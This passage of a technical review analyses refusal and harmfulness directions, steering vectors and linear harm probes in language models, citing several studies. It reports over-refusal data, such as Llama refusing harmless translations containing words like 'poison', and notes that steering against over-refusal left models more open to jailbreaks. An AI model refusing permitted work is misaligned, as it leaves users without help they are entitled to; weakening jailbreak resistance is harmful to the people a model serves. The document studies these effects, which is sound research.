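The shares add up to 1, so the core keeps its full strength in any mixture. Each tail shrinks to its category's share of the mixture, which is 9 percent for eleven equal categories. This fits most of the evidence. Averaging preserves the core, which mainly affects whether the model refuses, but mostly removes the tails, which affect the reason it gives. However, a category that makes up a large majority of the mixture keeps most of its tail. A direction built from 90 percent safety refusals should therefore make a model refuse on safety grounds, even when the real problem is a missing attachment. That prediction is untested, because Joad and colleagues didn't report the reasons a model gives when steered along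 a mixture of all eleven categories.

The core may represent something narrower than whether to refuse, however. Joad and colleagues also built a direction from harmless prompts that Gemma had wrongly refused. Its cosine similarity with the main direction was about 0.1, lower than expected if the main direction represented refusal in general, even though both were built by subtracting harmless prompts that Gemma had answered. This suggests that much of the main direction represents the harmfulness of the request, although the direction for wrongly refused prompts was less stable, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that over-refusal spreads over more dimensions than refusal of harmful requests. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that suppressing the safety direction left many of the non-safety refusals in place.

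Losing the reason for a refusal can matter to the user even when the refusal rate stays the same. In one of the rewriting tests, the prompt was "There must be a way to do this without getting punished. Any suggestions?" Without steering, Gemma asked what "this" referred to. When steered with a direction built from incomplete requests rewritten as unsafe ones, it declined to help with harmful or unethical acts. WildGuard often counts a request for more information as a refusal, so it could well score both replies the same, even though only the second treats the user as having asked for something wrong.

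## What gets mixed when all refused or harmful requests are pooled?

Unlike an ordinary request, the dog owner's request for a sedative is harmful, and the chatbot refuses it. Subtracting the mean representation of ordinary requests from that of requests like this one gives a vector that mixes the model's judgment of the request with its decision about how to reply. These don't always match, since a chatbot might refuse a harmless question such as "How do I kill the noise from next door?" or answer a harmful one that someone has disguised.

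### Two labels, nearly the same vector

Suppose that harmfulness shifts an activation by u_H and that being about to refuse shifts it by u_R. Let both shifts have length 1 and lie at right angles. The model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones. Subtracting the mean of the harmless requests from the mean of the harmful ones gives

v₁ = u_H + 0.9u_R

A researcher who wants a refusal vector might instead sort the same requests by whether the model refused. The refused pile is then 95 percent harmful and the answered pile 5 percent harmful, so

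v₂ = 0.9u_H + u_R

The vectors labeled "harmfulness" and "refusal" have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and each is an almost even blend of harmfulness and refusal. Better safety training makes this problem worse, because the vectors become identical when the model refuses every harmful request and no others.

One solution is to hold one variable fixed, as Kwon and colleagues did when they built ALTSTEER's refusal vector from harmful requests alone. In this example, that leaves only u_R. But the harmful requests that a model answers may be milder or better disguised than the ones it refuses, so harmfulness can still differ between the two groups even though every request is labeled harmful.

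### Reading the prompt at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the mismatched requests to find where in a prompt each variable shows up. In a chat prompt, fixed formatting tokens follow the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply.

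Zhao and colleagues looked at activations at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt. At each position, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the mismatched requests, which were harmful ones the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the mismatched requests tended to be closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they tended to be closer to the cluster that had received the same response from the model.

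The same two sets of text can therefore give different vectors depending on the token position. The mean difference mostly represents harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two vectors.

They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a pooled harmfulness vector should lose more than a pooled refusal vector.

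### Steering tests that tell the directions apart

Adding either vector to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusal rates can't show whether the vectors do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This separates recognizing harm from refusing, because the model now has to use an affirmative word to report harm.

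For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the harmfulness direction, but not the refusal direction, changes the model's judgment of the request.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. In an example about a harmful request, Zhao and colleagues show the refusal direction changing a correct "Certainly" to "No". They take this to mean that the direction triggers words that mean refusal. If so, the answer "No" is no longer a reliable sign that the model judges a request harmless, because a vector that only makes negative words more likely would also leave the answer at "No", whatever happened to the model's judgment. A version of the test with neutral answers,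 such as "A" and "B" assigned at random, would avoid this problem.

A later replication had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered two models along a harmfulness direction and counted how many judgments flipped. In Qwen2.5 14B, 33 percent flipped. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23 percent flipped at first, but none did in a stricter test that matched the steering strength to that of a random direction.

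### The blend depends on layer and position

The harmfulness and refusal directions are more separate in some layers than in others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between the two peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, where they were close to right angles. Researchers often steer near the middle of a model, so they may be using the layers where harmfulness and refusal are hardest to separate.

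Chua and colleagues tested whether the late separation was a side effect of reading the two directions at different tokens. They built a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the replies. At layer 27, the harmfulness direction from the prompt was still similar to the one from the reply, and the same was true of the two refusal directions. Token position alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between harmfulness and refusal at that layer.

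In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends heavily on which tokens they are read from. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.977 when both directions came from the end of the request, but only 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later token. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high similarity to overlap between the sets of prompts used to compute the two directions, which is the problem with v₁ and v₂ above.

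Harmful requests tend to be ones a model would call immoral, so a pooled vector may also contain moral disapproval. Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction for refusing with the direction for giving a disapproving moral judgment, both at the last token before the reply. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3 7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Refusal may still depend on moral content even when the cosine similarity is low. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests, then copied only the part that represents moral content. The moral part alone produced 85 percent of the full effect on refusal in Llama but only 24 percent in OLMo-3, where a single harmfulness direction produced about as much. A pooled average may therefore capture different causes of refusal in different models.

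### Over-refusal depends on the task

Over-refusal adds another variable, the user's task. Suppose the dog owner asks for a French translation of "My neighbor threatened to poison the dog." The request is harmless, but a chatbot might refuse it because of the word "poison". Maskey, Dras and Naseem studied such cases in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B five tasks: analyzing sentiment, translating, answering questions from supplied text, decrypting ciphers and rephrasing. The text in each task was harmless, harmless but sensitive, or harmful.

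They measured how clearly the activations formed groups using silhouette scores. A silhouette score compares a point's average distance a to members of its own group with its average distance b to members of the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, a score near 0 means a point is about as far from its own group as from the nearest other one, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group. The average score for grouping by task peaked at 0.45, at layer 12. For grouping by refusal within each task, it peaked at 0.17, in a later layer. A typical point with a score of 0.45 is 55 percent as far from its own group as from the nearest other one, while a point with a score of 0.17 is 83 percent as far.

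Pooling requests can also mix languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal directions for most of the languages tested diverged from the English one. Harmful and harmless prompts were also less separated in Belarusian and Bashkir than in English, with silhouette scores of 0.169, 0.046 and 0.356 respectively.

Over-refused and answered prompts could still form distinct groups with a score of 0.17. If a group is a round cloud in d dimensions with standard deviation σ in each, two of its members are typically about σ√(2d) apart, even if the group is perfectly distinct. With d = 10, roughly the effective number of dimensions that Reblitz-Richardson measured just before the reply in the same model, a score of 0.17 puts the two centroids about 3σ apart, which is enough for two separate peaks. The scores do show that refusal affects the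 activations less than the task does.

In a larger set of twelve tasks, Maskey and colleagues found that, at layer 12, the distance between the centroids of over-refused and answered requests within a task was about half the average distance between tasks. They describe over-refusal as a small displacement inside each task's cluster, whereas harmful refusals have their own region.

### Why pooling exaggerates the separation

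When Maskey and colleagues pooled the tasks, the distance between refused and answered prompts became much larger. The mixture formula shows how this can happen. Let tₖ be the centroid of the answered prompts in task k, and let eₖ be the shift from answered to refused prompts within that task. If task k makes up a share qₖ of the refused prompts and pₖ of the answered ones, the pooled difference is

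v = Σₖ qₖeₖ + Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)tₖ

The first sum is the average effect of refusal. The second is unrelated to refusal and is zero when each task makes up the same share of one pile as of the other.

For example, suppose answered translations are at (0,0), answered cipher prompts are at (10,0), and refusal shifts a translation by (0,1). If all the refused prompts are translations and the answered ones are split evenly between the two tasks, the refused mean is (0,1) and the answered mean is (5,0). Their difference, (−5,1), mostly separates translations from cipher prompts. It is about five times as long as the real refusal shift and has a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with it.

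In the Llama experiment, all 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation, while 74 of the 157 answered prompts asked the model to decrypt a cipher or answer from supplied text. A pooled over-refusal vector would include a large component pointing away from decryption and answering from supplied text. Computing the difference within each task and then averaging would remove that component.

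### One direction or many?

The mean over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. Maskey and colleagues interpret this as partial overlap, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Both directions are computed by subtracting the mean of the answered harmless prompts, which can produce a similarity of this size by itself. The similarity also changed with the set of tasks, and was 0.67 for the same model on the larger set.

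Over-refusal also seems to take up more dimensions. The researchers consistently needed more principal components (lines of greatest variation) to account for 80 percent of the variation in over-refusals than in harmful refusals, even though they had fewer examples of over-refusal. But the count includes every way the prompts vary, such as subject and wording, so it doesn't show how many separate directions cause over-refusal.

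A more direct measure is how much of a set of task-specific directions a single direction can capture. Maskey and colleagues report it for three models, using the larger set of tasks:

| Model | Peak silhouette score for task | Over-refusal captured by one direction | Harmful refusal captured by one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.454 | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.551 | 74.6% | 78.9% |
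| Gemma 3 4B | 0.445 | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Activations group by task in all three models, and one direction summarizes harmful refusal about equally well in each. Only in Llama does one direction summarize over-refusal much less well than harmful refusal. In Gemma, the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so a single vector might represent both fairly well. The evidence for the claim that over-refusal needs a separate direction for each task therefore comes mainly from Llama.

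### What the prompts' wording may explain

Some of the geometry could come from differences in wording, because the harmful instructions, the sensitive but safe text and the ordinary text each came from a different dataset. A linear probe separated over-refusals from harmful refusals almost perfectly starting at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have been detecting surface differences between the datasets.

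The grouping by task has a similar weakness. Every translation prompt opens with the same instruction, and a probe could already identify the task with 80 percent accuracy at the first layer. Varying the wording of each instruction would show how much of the 0.45 comes from repeated phrases.

The task does affect behavior, though. The larger experiment put the same texts into different tasks, and the model over-refused 36.7 percent of translations and 24.0 percent of requests for keywords, but only 1.6 percent of requests to label parts of speech. Some of these refusals may be defensible, because the researchers count any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal even when the text is harmful, as when the model declines to translate a question about making a poison gas.

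### Does steering by task help?

Maskey and colleagues compared a single global correction with a method that adapts its steering to the task. The task-specific method reduced over-refusals from 55 percent to zero, while the global one reduced them to 25 percent. But refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 65 percent to 30 percent with the task-specific method and to 20 percent with the global one. The task-specific method did better on both measures, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals, which would be unacceptable in most deployed systems. The results come from single runs on one model.

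Single vectors can do better than the global correction did. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behavior so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. With a mean-difference vector, Llama 3B answered 100 percent of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious, up from 68 percent, but its safety score on harmful requests fell from 0.95 to 0.87. In the other three models, the share answered rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, and the safety score changed by at most 0.04 in either direction.

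These results count against the claim that reducing over-refusal requires a separate intervention for each task, although Goyal and Daumé didn't compare tasks such as translation and decryption. They also found that every method made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the model still refused plainly harmful requests. A vector can seem to separate over-refusal from correct refusal on ordinary prompts and still weaken something the model relies on to resist jailbreaks.

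### Is harmful refusal one direction or several?

Maskey and colleagues call the harmful-refusal direction universal, but they varied the task and kept the reason for refusing, harmful content, the same. Joad and colleagues instead varied the reason and found distinct directions for different categories of refusal. Their lowest cosine similarities were between refusals over harm and refusals for reasons such as a missing attachment.

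Two papers' measurements of harm-related refusals nearly agree. The seven safety directions in Joad and colleagues' *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* have an average cosine similarity of 0.71. If they have equal lengths, the formula for averaging many directions implies that a single direction can capture at least 75 percent of their total squared length. Maskey and colleagues report 73.5 to 79.7 percent for harmful refusal. The papers differ in whether they emphasize the three-quarters that the directions share or the rest. For all eleven of Joad and colleagues' directions, the same formula gives a minimum of only 59 percent.

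The remaining differences between the safety directions may come from harmfulness rather than refusal. Each direction is computed by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, so it mixes the two. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary by category, which could make the combined directions differ even when the refusal part is the same. Comparing refused and answered requests that are equally harmful, within each category, would show how much of the difference remains.

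## Why does mean-difference steering work on some examples and fail on others?

A vector that captures most of a behavior can still fail on a particular request. Suppose a redirection vector makes a chatbot offer safe alternatives more often across a thousand requests. The same vector might change nothing when the dog owner asks about sedatives, and it might make an alternative less likely on another request. These failures can be missed in the average because large gains on some requests can outweigh losses on others.

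### Vectors that push the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure these failures example by example. They applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test a model for a trait or an opinion. For each question, they computed

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

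where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the resulting values of m. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that it does the opposite.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. Those for one kind of corrigibility clustered around a single positive value, but those for a preference for immediate rewards formed two clusters. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. The datasets that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B also tended to be hard in Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order in both models). The cause therefore seems to lie mostly in the behavior or the dataset. The model may matter more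 for other methods. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three of them on up to 36 models and found that the results varied substantially between models.

The answer format was part of the cause. Many vectors worked better when the behavior's answer was "A" than when it was "B", or the reverse, and similarly for "Yes" and "No". Suppose a vector raises m by 1 by promoting the behavior, but also raises the score of B by 3 relative to A. It then changes m by +4 when B shows the behavior and by −2 when A does. If the questions are split evenly between the two cases, the average change is +1, so the vector appears to work even though it lowers m on half of the questions.

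Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so balancing doesn't prevent this problem. The letters and words explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others. For behaviors that resisted steering, they suggested that the datasets might be too small or poor in quality, that the behavior might not correspond to a direction, or that the model might represent it as several separate behaviors.

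### Agreement among the examples

In the 2025 master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors. Braun used 36 datasets of the same kind and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, built each vector from layer 13 activations for 250 pairs of answers, and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering pushed the model away from the intended behavior on 3 to 50 percent of the test questions, depending on the dataset.

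Braun measured directional agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's own difference vector, Δᵢ, and the steering vector v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, v)

Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiments, reports that average agreement fell steadily from 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets to 0.19 in the six least steerable.

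Even an agreement of 0.48 is low. By the earlier formula for averaging many directions, two differences from the same dataset then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.23. At an agreement of 0.19, that similarity is about 0.03. Agreement can't quite reach zero in practice, because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with, so even 250 unrelated directions would have an agreement of 0.06.

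Braun also found that the differences were typically about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. This is nearly the same finding as the one about agreement, because if all the differences have length L, the agreement equals ‖v‖/L. An agreement of 0.48 then implies that the differences are 2.1 times as long as v, and 0.19 implies 5.3 times.

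Having too few examples doesn't explain the failures well. In most datasets, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500. So even an accurate estimate of the average can steer badly.

### Separation along the steering line

The other predictor is how well v separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two centroids and computed the discriminability index:

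d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two sets of projections, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. The index d′ is the distance between the means in units of the typical spread. If both sets are bell-shaped with the same spread, a cutoff halfway between the means mislabels 31 percent of the activations when d′ is 1, 16 percent when it is 2, and 2 percent when it is 4.

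Datasets with a higher d′ were also easier to steer, by the same measures. The two sets of activations formed tight clusters with a clear gap for one kind of corrigibility, but overlapped heavily for belief in average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being.

Both measures rise when v is long compared with the variation among examples, and Braun found that they correlate with each other. They are therefore not fully independent evidence and are best treated as two measurements of the same property. Braun also acknowledges that the correlations don't establish a cause.

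In the hard datasets, two trained classifiers found directions along which the two kinds of answers overlapped little or not at all. This does not show that the model separates the answers well or that averaging misses the right direction, because Braun measured the overlap on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In the model's 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points perfectly, even with random labels. Only new examples could show whether these directions separate answers outside the training data.

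### Seven ways to prompt for the same behavior

Perhaps the vectors fail because the training prompts bring out the behavior weakly. To find out, Braun varied three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. Using every combination except none at all gives seven types of prompt. Braun and colleagues report the average change in m and the share of questions that moved the wrong way:

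| Training prompt | Effect, all 36 datasets | Wrong way | Effect, six most steerable | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.30 | 33.2% | 2.74 | 17.5% |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% | 2.12 | 9.5% |
| Examples | 0.79 | 34.7% | 2.34 | 11.7% |
| Answer and instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% | 2.71 | 16.8% |
| Answer and examples | 0.63 | 42.9% | 2.59 | 22.5% |
| Instruction and examples | 0.99 | 29.9% | 3.15 | 10.3% |
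| All three | 0.58 | 42.8% | 2.55 | 22.3% |

An increase of 1.30 in m multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 3.7, and an increase of 0.58 multiplies them by about 1.8. These averages are not especially close, but no type was best across the datasets, and with every type at least 29 percent of the questions moved the wrong way.

Vectors for the same behavior pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet largely the same datasets were easy to steer across types, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behavior, and that better training data can't fix it.

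The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it changed the text around the questions but not the questions themselves. Braun and colleagues are more cautious in the workshop paper, where they leave open the possibility that poorly chosen training data causes the disagreement. The test questions also looked most like the prompts with a filled-in answer, which may have favored vectors built from those prompts.

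The results with instruction prompts also show that high agreement among pairs isn't enough for reliable steering. In most datasets, a vector built from ten pairs with instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector. That requires agreement of at least about 0.7 among individual pairs, well above the 0.48 of the best datasets with filled-in answers. But over all 36 datasets, the share of questions that moved the wrong way was only 4 points lower with instructions. Every pair contained the same two opposing instructions, so the differences may have agreed partly because the same text produced them.

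### Predicting failure before it happens

More recent work tries to predict steering success without generating and judging complete replies. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* tests 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three small models, for a total of 1.4 million steered replies. A language model judge labels each reply as showing too little of the concept, succeeding, or losing coherence because the steering was too strong.

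Mean-difference steering succeeded in 16 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. These rates are low partly because many of the strengths tested were too weak or too strong. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, and less between prompts. A single strength can therefore fail on some examples even if the direction suits all of them.

Formatting concepts, such as emojis or capital letters, had the lowest success rates, at 9 to 12 percent. Writing in capitals is a very uniform behavior, so averaging several behaviors together is unlikely to explain these failures. Replacing the mean difference with the weights of a trained probe raised the overall success rate slightly in two models and lowered it from 19 to 11 percent in the third.

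The paper's predictor compares the model's activations with and without steering over the first six tokens of the reply. Its F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 for concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 for new ones. Activations early in the reply therefore give some indication of whether steering will work, though the predictor doesn't explain why a vector fails.

Other predictors can be measured without steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies the features of sparse autoencoders, and in a model with 9 billion parameters finds a rank correlation of −0.49 between a feature's steerability and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor, so features with close neighbors tended to be less steerable. Close neighbors might matter for averaged vectors too, but the experiment steered along single features.

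### What else a vector changes

A vector can also work on the examples it was built for but make the model behave worse on others. Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also checked for side effects on unrelated abilities and tested the vectors on a new set of harmless requests.

Mean-difference steering mostly preserved general abilities. Across the four models, the change in score ranged from −7 to +1 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from −1 to +5 on grade-school mathematics. The share of harmless requests that the models answered also rose by 15 to 34 percentage points on a second benchmark, which was not used to build the vectors.

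One of the other methods trains a vector directly on the desired replies. In Llama 8B, this vector increased the share of harmless requests the model answered by 4 points on the benchmark used for training but reduced it by 21 points on the other. The vector would have seemed to work if it had been tested only on the first benchmark.

### Why low agreement doesn't reveal groups

A dataset with no groups can have the same low agreement as one with several, so low agreement alone doesn't show that a behavior consists of several groups.

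In the earlier example of two equal groups, with differences of (4,0) and (0,4), every difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the mean if the differences vary little within each group.

Now suppose the differences form a single diffuse cloud in 4,096 dimensions. Each difference is the sum of a shared vector and its own random vector, both of length 2.8. In so many dimensions, the random vectors are almost at right angles to the shared vector and to one another. Each difference therefore has a length of about 4 and a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the mean, as in the two groups.

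The average cosine similarity between two differences is also 0.5 in both datasets, so only the individual similarities can distinguish them. In the grouped dataset, half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0, while in the cloud nearly all are close to 0.5. Real groups are less tidy, so telling them apart from a cloud requires formal tests.

Braun's figures are too low to come from two tight, equal groups at right angles. By the earlier formula, a figure of 0.48 would require about four such groups, and 0.19 would require about 28. Two groups pointing in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.93, would also give 0.19, as would one very diffuse cloud.

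Braun found that the lengths of the differences had a single peak in every dataset, and argued that complex distributions with several peaks are not what makes steering unreliable. A single peak rules out groups with very different lengths, but not groups with different directions. For example, (4,0) and (0,4) point in different directions but both have length 4.

Steering results for different prompt types correlated much more weakly across individual questions than across datasets, and some of the correlations were negative. This counts against the simplest version of the grouping explanation, in which a fixed minority of questions needs a different steering direction, because we might then expect the same questions to fail whichever prompts the vector came from. However, vectors that point in different directions could each suit a different group of questions.

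### A group that has nothing to do with the behavior

The datasets do have at least one likely source of groups, which is the answer letter. When "A" shows the behavior, the difference between the two activations includes the step from B to A. When "B" shows it, the difference includes the opposite step. If the behavior contributes 1 unit and the letter contributes w units at right angles to it, the differences are (1, w) and (1, −w). With equal numbers of each, the mean is (1, 0), and

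agreement = 1/√(1 + w²)

A letter effect 1.8 times as large as the behavior's effect reduces agreement to 0.48, and one 5.2 times as large reduces it to 0.19. Panickssery and colleagues could always tell A from B in the activations, so a large letter effect is plausible. It would also help explain why agreement was higher for prompts with instructions and no filled-in answer, because those prompts contain no contrasting letters.

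If this is right, many of the datasets contain two real groups that don't reflect differences in corrigibility or utilitarianism. The two clusters of slopes that Tan and colleagues found could have the same source. Researchers could check by removing the average letter effect from each difference and measuring agreement again. Any remaining disagreement would be better evidence about the behavior.

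### Rival explanations

Steering could fail even when the examples don't fall into distinct groups, because the activations for the two answers overlap. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may represent only roughly how average utilitarianism differs from other moral views. Its activations for the two answers would then differ mostly in irrelevant ways, and sorting the examples into groups wouldn't produce a better vector. If a probe also did badly on new questions, the information would probably be missing from the activations or hard to read from them.

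Braun thinks a constant push is too simple for some behaviors, and curvature is the explanation closest to that view. If a behavior follows a curve through activation space, the right push changes gradually with the starting point, rather than abruptly as it would with separate groups. Braun interprets the seven different vectors as different straight-line approximations of one nonlinear representation. But the experiment tested only constant pushes, so the results can't show that a curved method would do better. The vectors could also differ because many directions produce the same behavior without any curvature, as in the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

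Noisy labels would also lower agreement and make steering look less reliable than it is. If a share q of the pairs have their answers swapped, and the differences are otherwise identical, v shrinks to 1 − 2q of its correct length. With a quarter of the labels wrong, v is half as long but still points the right way, and even a perfect vector would appear to push a quarter of the test questions in the wrong direction. Label noise probably plays some part, since a language model wrote most of the questions, but one label in three would have to be wrong to explain the whole average of 33 percent.

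Steering may also fail on some behaviors because it is applied at the wrong layer. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model, then searched all the layers again for the datasets that steered worst. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so the choice of layer doesn't explain most of those failures. However, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers 24 families of concepts and describes some that are present in a model's activations before they are aligned with its output. Steering had no effect on these until late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model. Tan and colleagues' datasets may share a best layer because they all use multiple-choice questions. Behaviors in open-ended replies might not share one.

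## Does a probe with one prototype miss part of a class?

An average can also fail on some examples when researchers use it to detect a behavior rather than produce it. Suppose a company's probe uses one prototype for harmful requests, the centroid of thousands of examples mostly about weapons and fraud. The probe might catch the dog owner's request for a sedative but miss a later request for the neighbor's medical records, because invading privacy may have little in common with poisoning an animal.

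### How probes choose a boundary

With two classes, a prototype probe's boundary lies halfway between the centroids, at right angles to the line joining them, and nothing else about the examples affects it. Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression also produce flat boundaries, but theirs can tilt away from that right angle.

Linear discriminant analysis projects activations onto

w = Σ⁻¹(ā − b̄)

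where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the examples within each class vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. The moderation method of Chrabąszcz and colleagues makes a similar adjustment. Logistic regression doesn't use the centroids directly. It adjusts its weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, so the examples near the boundary matter most.

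The difference matters when a class contains a small group. In the earlier mixture, 90 percent of the good examples are around (4,0) and 10 percent around (0,4), with as many neutral examples as good ones around (0,0). Linear discriminant analysis treats the gap between the two good groups as variation within the class, so it gives less weight to differences along the line joining them. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, linear discriminant analysis correctly classifies 97 percent of the smaller group, while the prototype probe correctly classifies less than 1 percent. With a standard deviation of 1, the figures are 54 and 9 percent. If each group is a single point, logistic regression with no penalty on large weights converges to the earlier rule "x + y is greater than 2", which classifies all three groups correctly.

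All three methods fail if no flat boundary can separate all the good groups from the neutral examples, as when the neutral examples lie between two good groups. In thousands of dimensions, the neutral center is unlikely to lie exactly between the centers of the good groups. A more likely problem is that a suitable boundary exists but passes too close to the groups, or that there are too few examples to find it. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, whereas two centroids have 8,192. A prototype probe can therefore do better than the other methods when data are scarce, even though its boundary is cruder.

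### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes averaged 90 percent accuracy on held-out data, and accuracy varied little between kinds of harm.

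The researchers then measured the effective rank of the 55 probes. They found the direction that accounts for the most of the probe vectors' total squared length, then the next, and so on, and counted how many they needed to reach a chosen share of the total. In all but one layer, a single direction was enough to reach 95 percent. If the vectors in those layers have equal lengths, their typical cosine similarity with that direction is at least 0.97.

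Using the same harmless prompts for every probe can't explain such close agreement. If that were the only cause, probes for unrelated categories would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and by the earlier formula, one direction would capture only about 51 percent of the total. But all the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so every probe could have learned the same difference in style.

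Results on new data support this suspicion. Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score from any of them, which makes the overall rule nonlinear but doesn't help much if the probes are nearly the same. On harmful prompts from HarmBench and grade-school mathematics problems, average accuracy fell to 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the early and late layers, the combined probe labeled many harmful prompts safe.

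But steering Llama away from the dominant direction raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 89 percent to as much as 100 percent, so the direction probably represents more than the dataset's style.

Shah and colleagues also sorted the probe vectors into clusters, which matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. When they removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes were still 87 percent accurate, but this isn't evidence that harm forms several groups. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear probes can keep working until the class means are equal, and removing one trained direction leaves any part of the mean difference that lies in other directions.

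### Seven kinds of harm during training

Directions built from more examples are less similar. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during its training. For each version, they built mean-difference vectors for seven kinds of harm, using 1,000 harmful prompts per kind, and a general direction from a balanced mixture of all seven.

Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction, and financial crime and drugs usually did too. Discrimination was farther away, hate speech was farther still, and privacy violations were the farthest. This arrangement formed within the first few thousand training steps and then changed little. The main later change came when the developers began fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, which moved privacy violations and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction.

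Each direction detected its own kind of harm almost perfectly even at initialization, before the model had learned anything, so the directions must have been picking up differences in wording. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. On a test set whose harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones, the untrained model scored close to chance, and later versions did better. Privacy was already an outlier at initialization, so its distance from the other categories may partly reflect how people phrase privacy-related requests.

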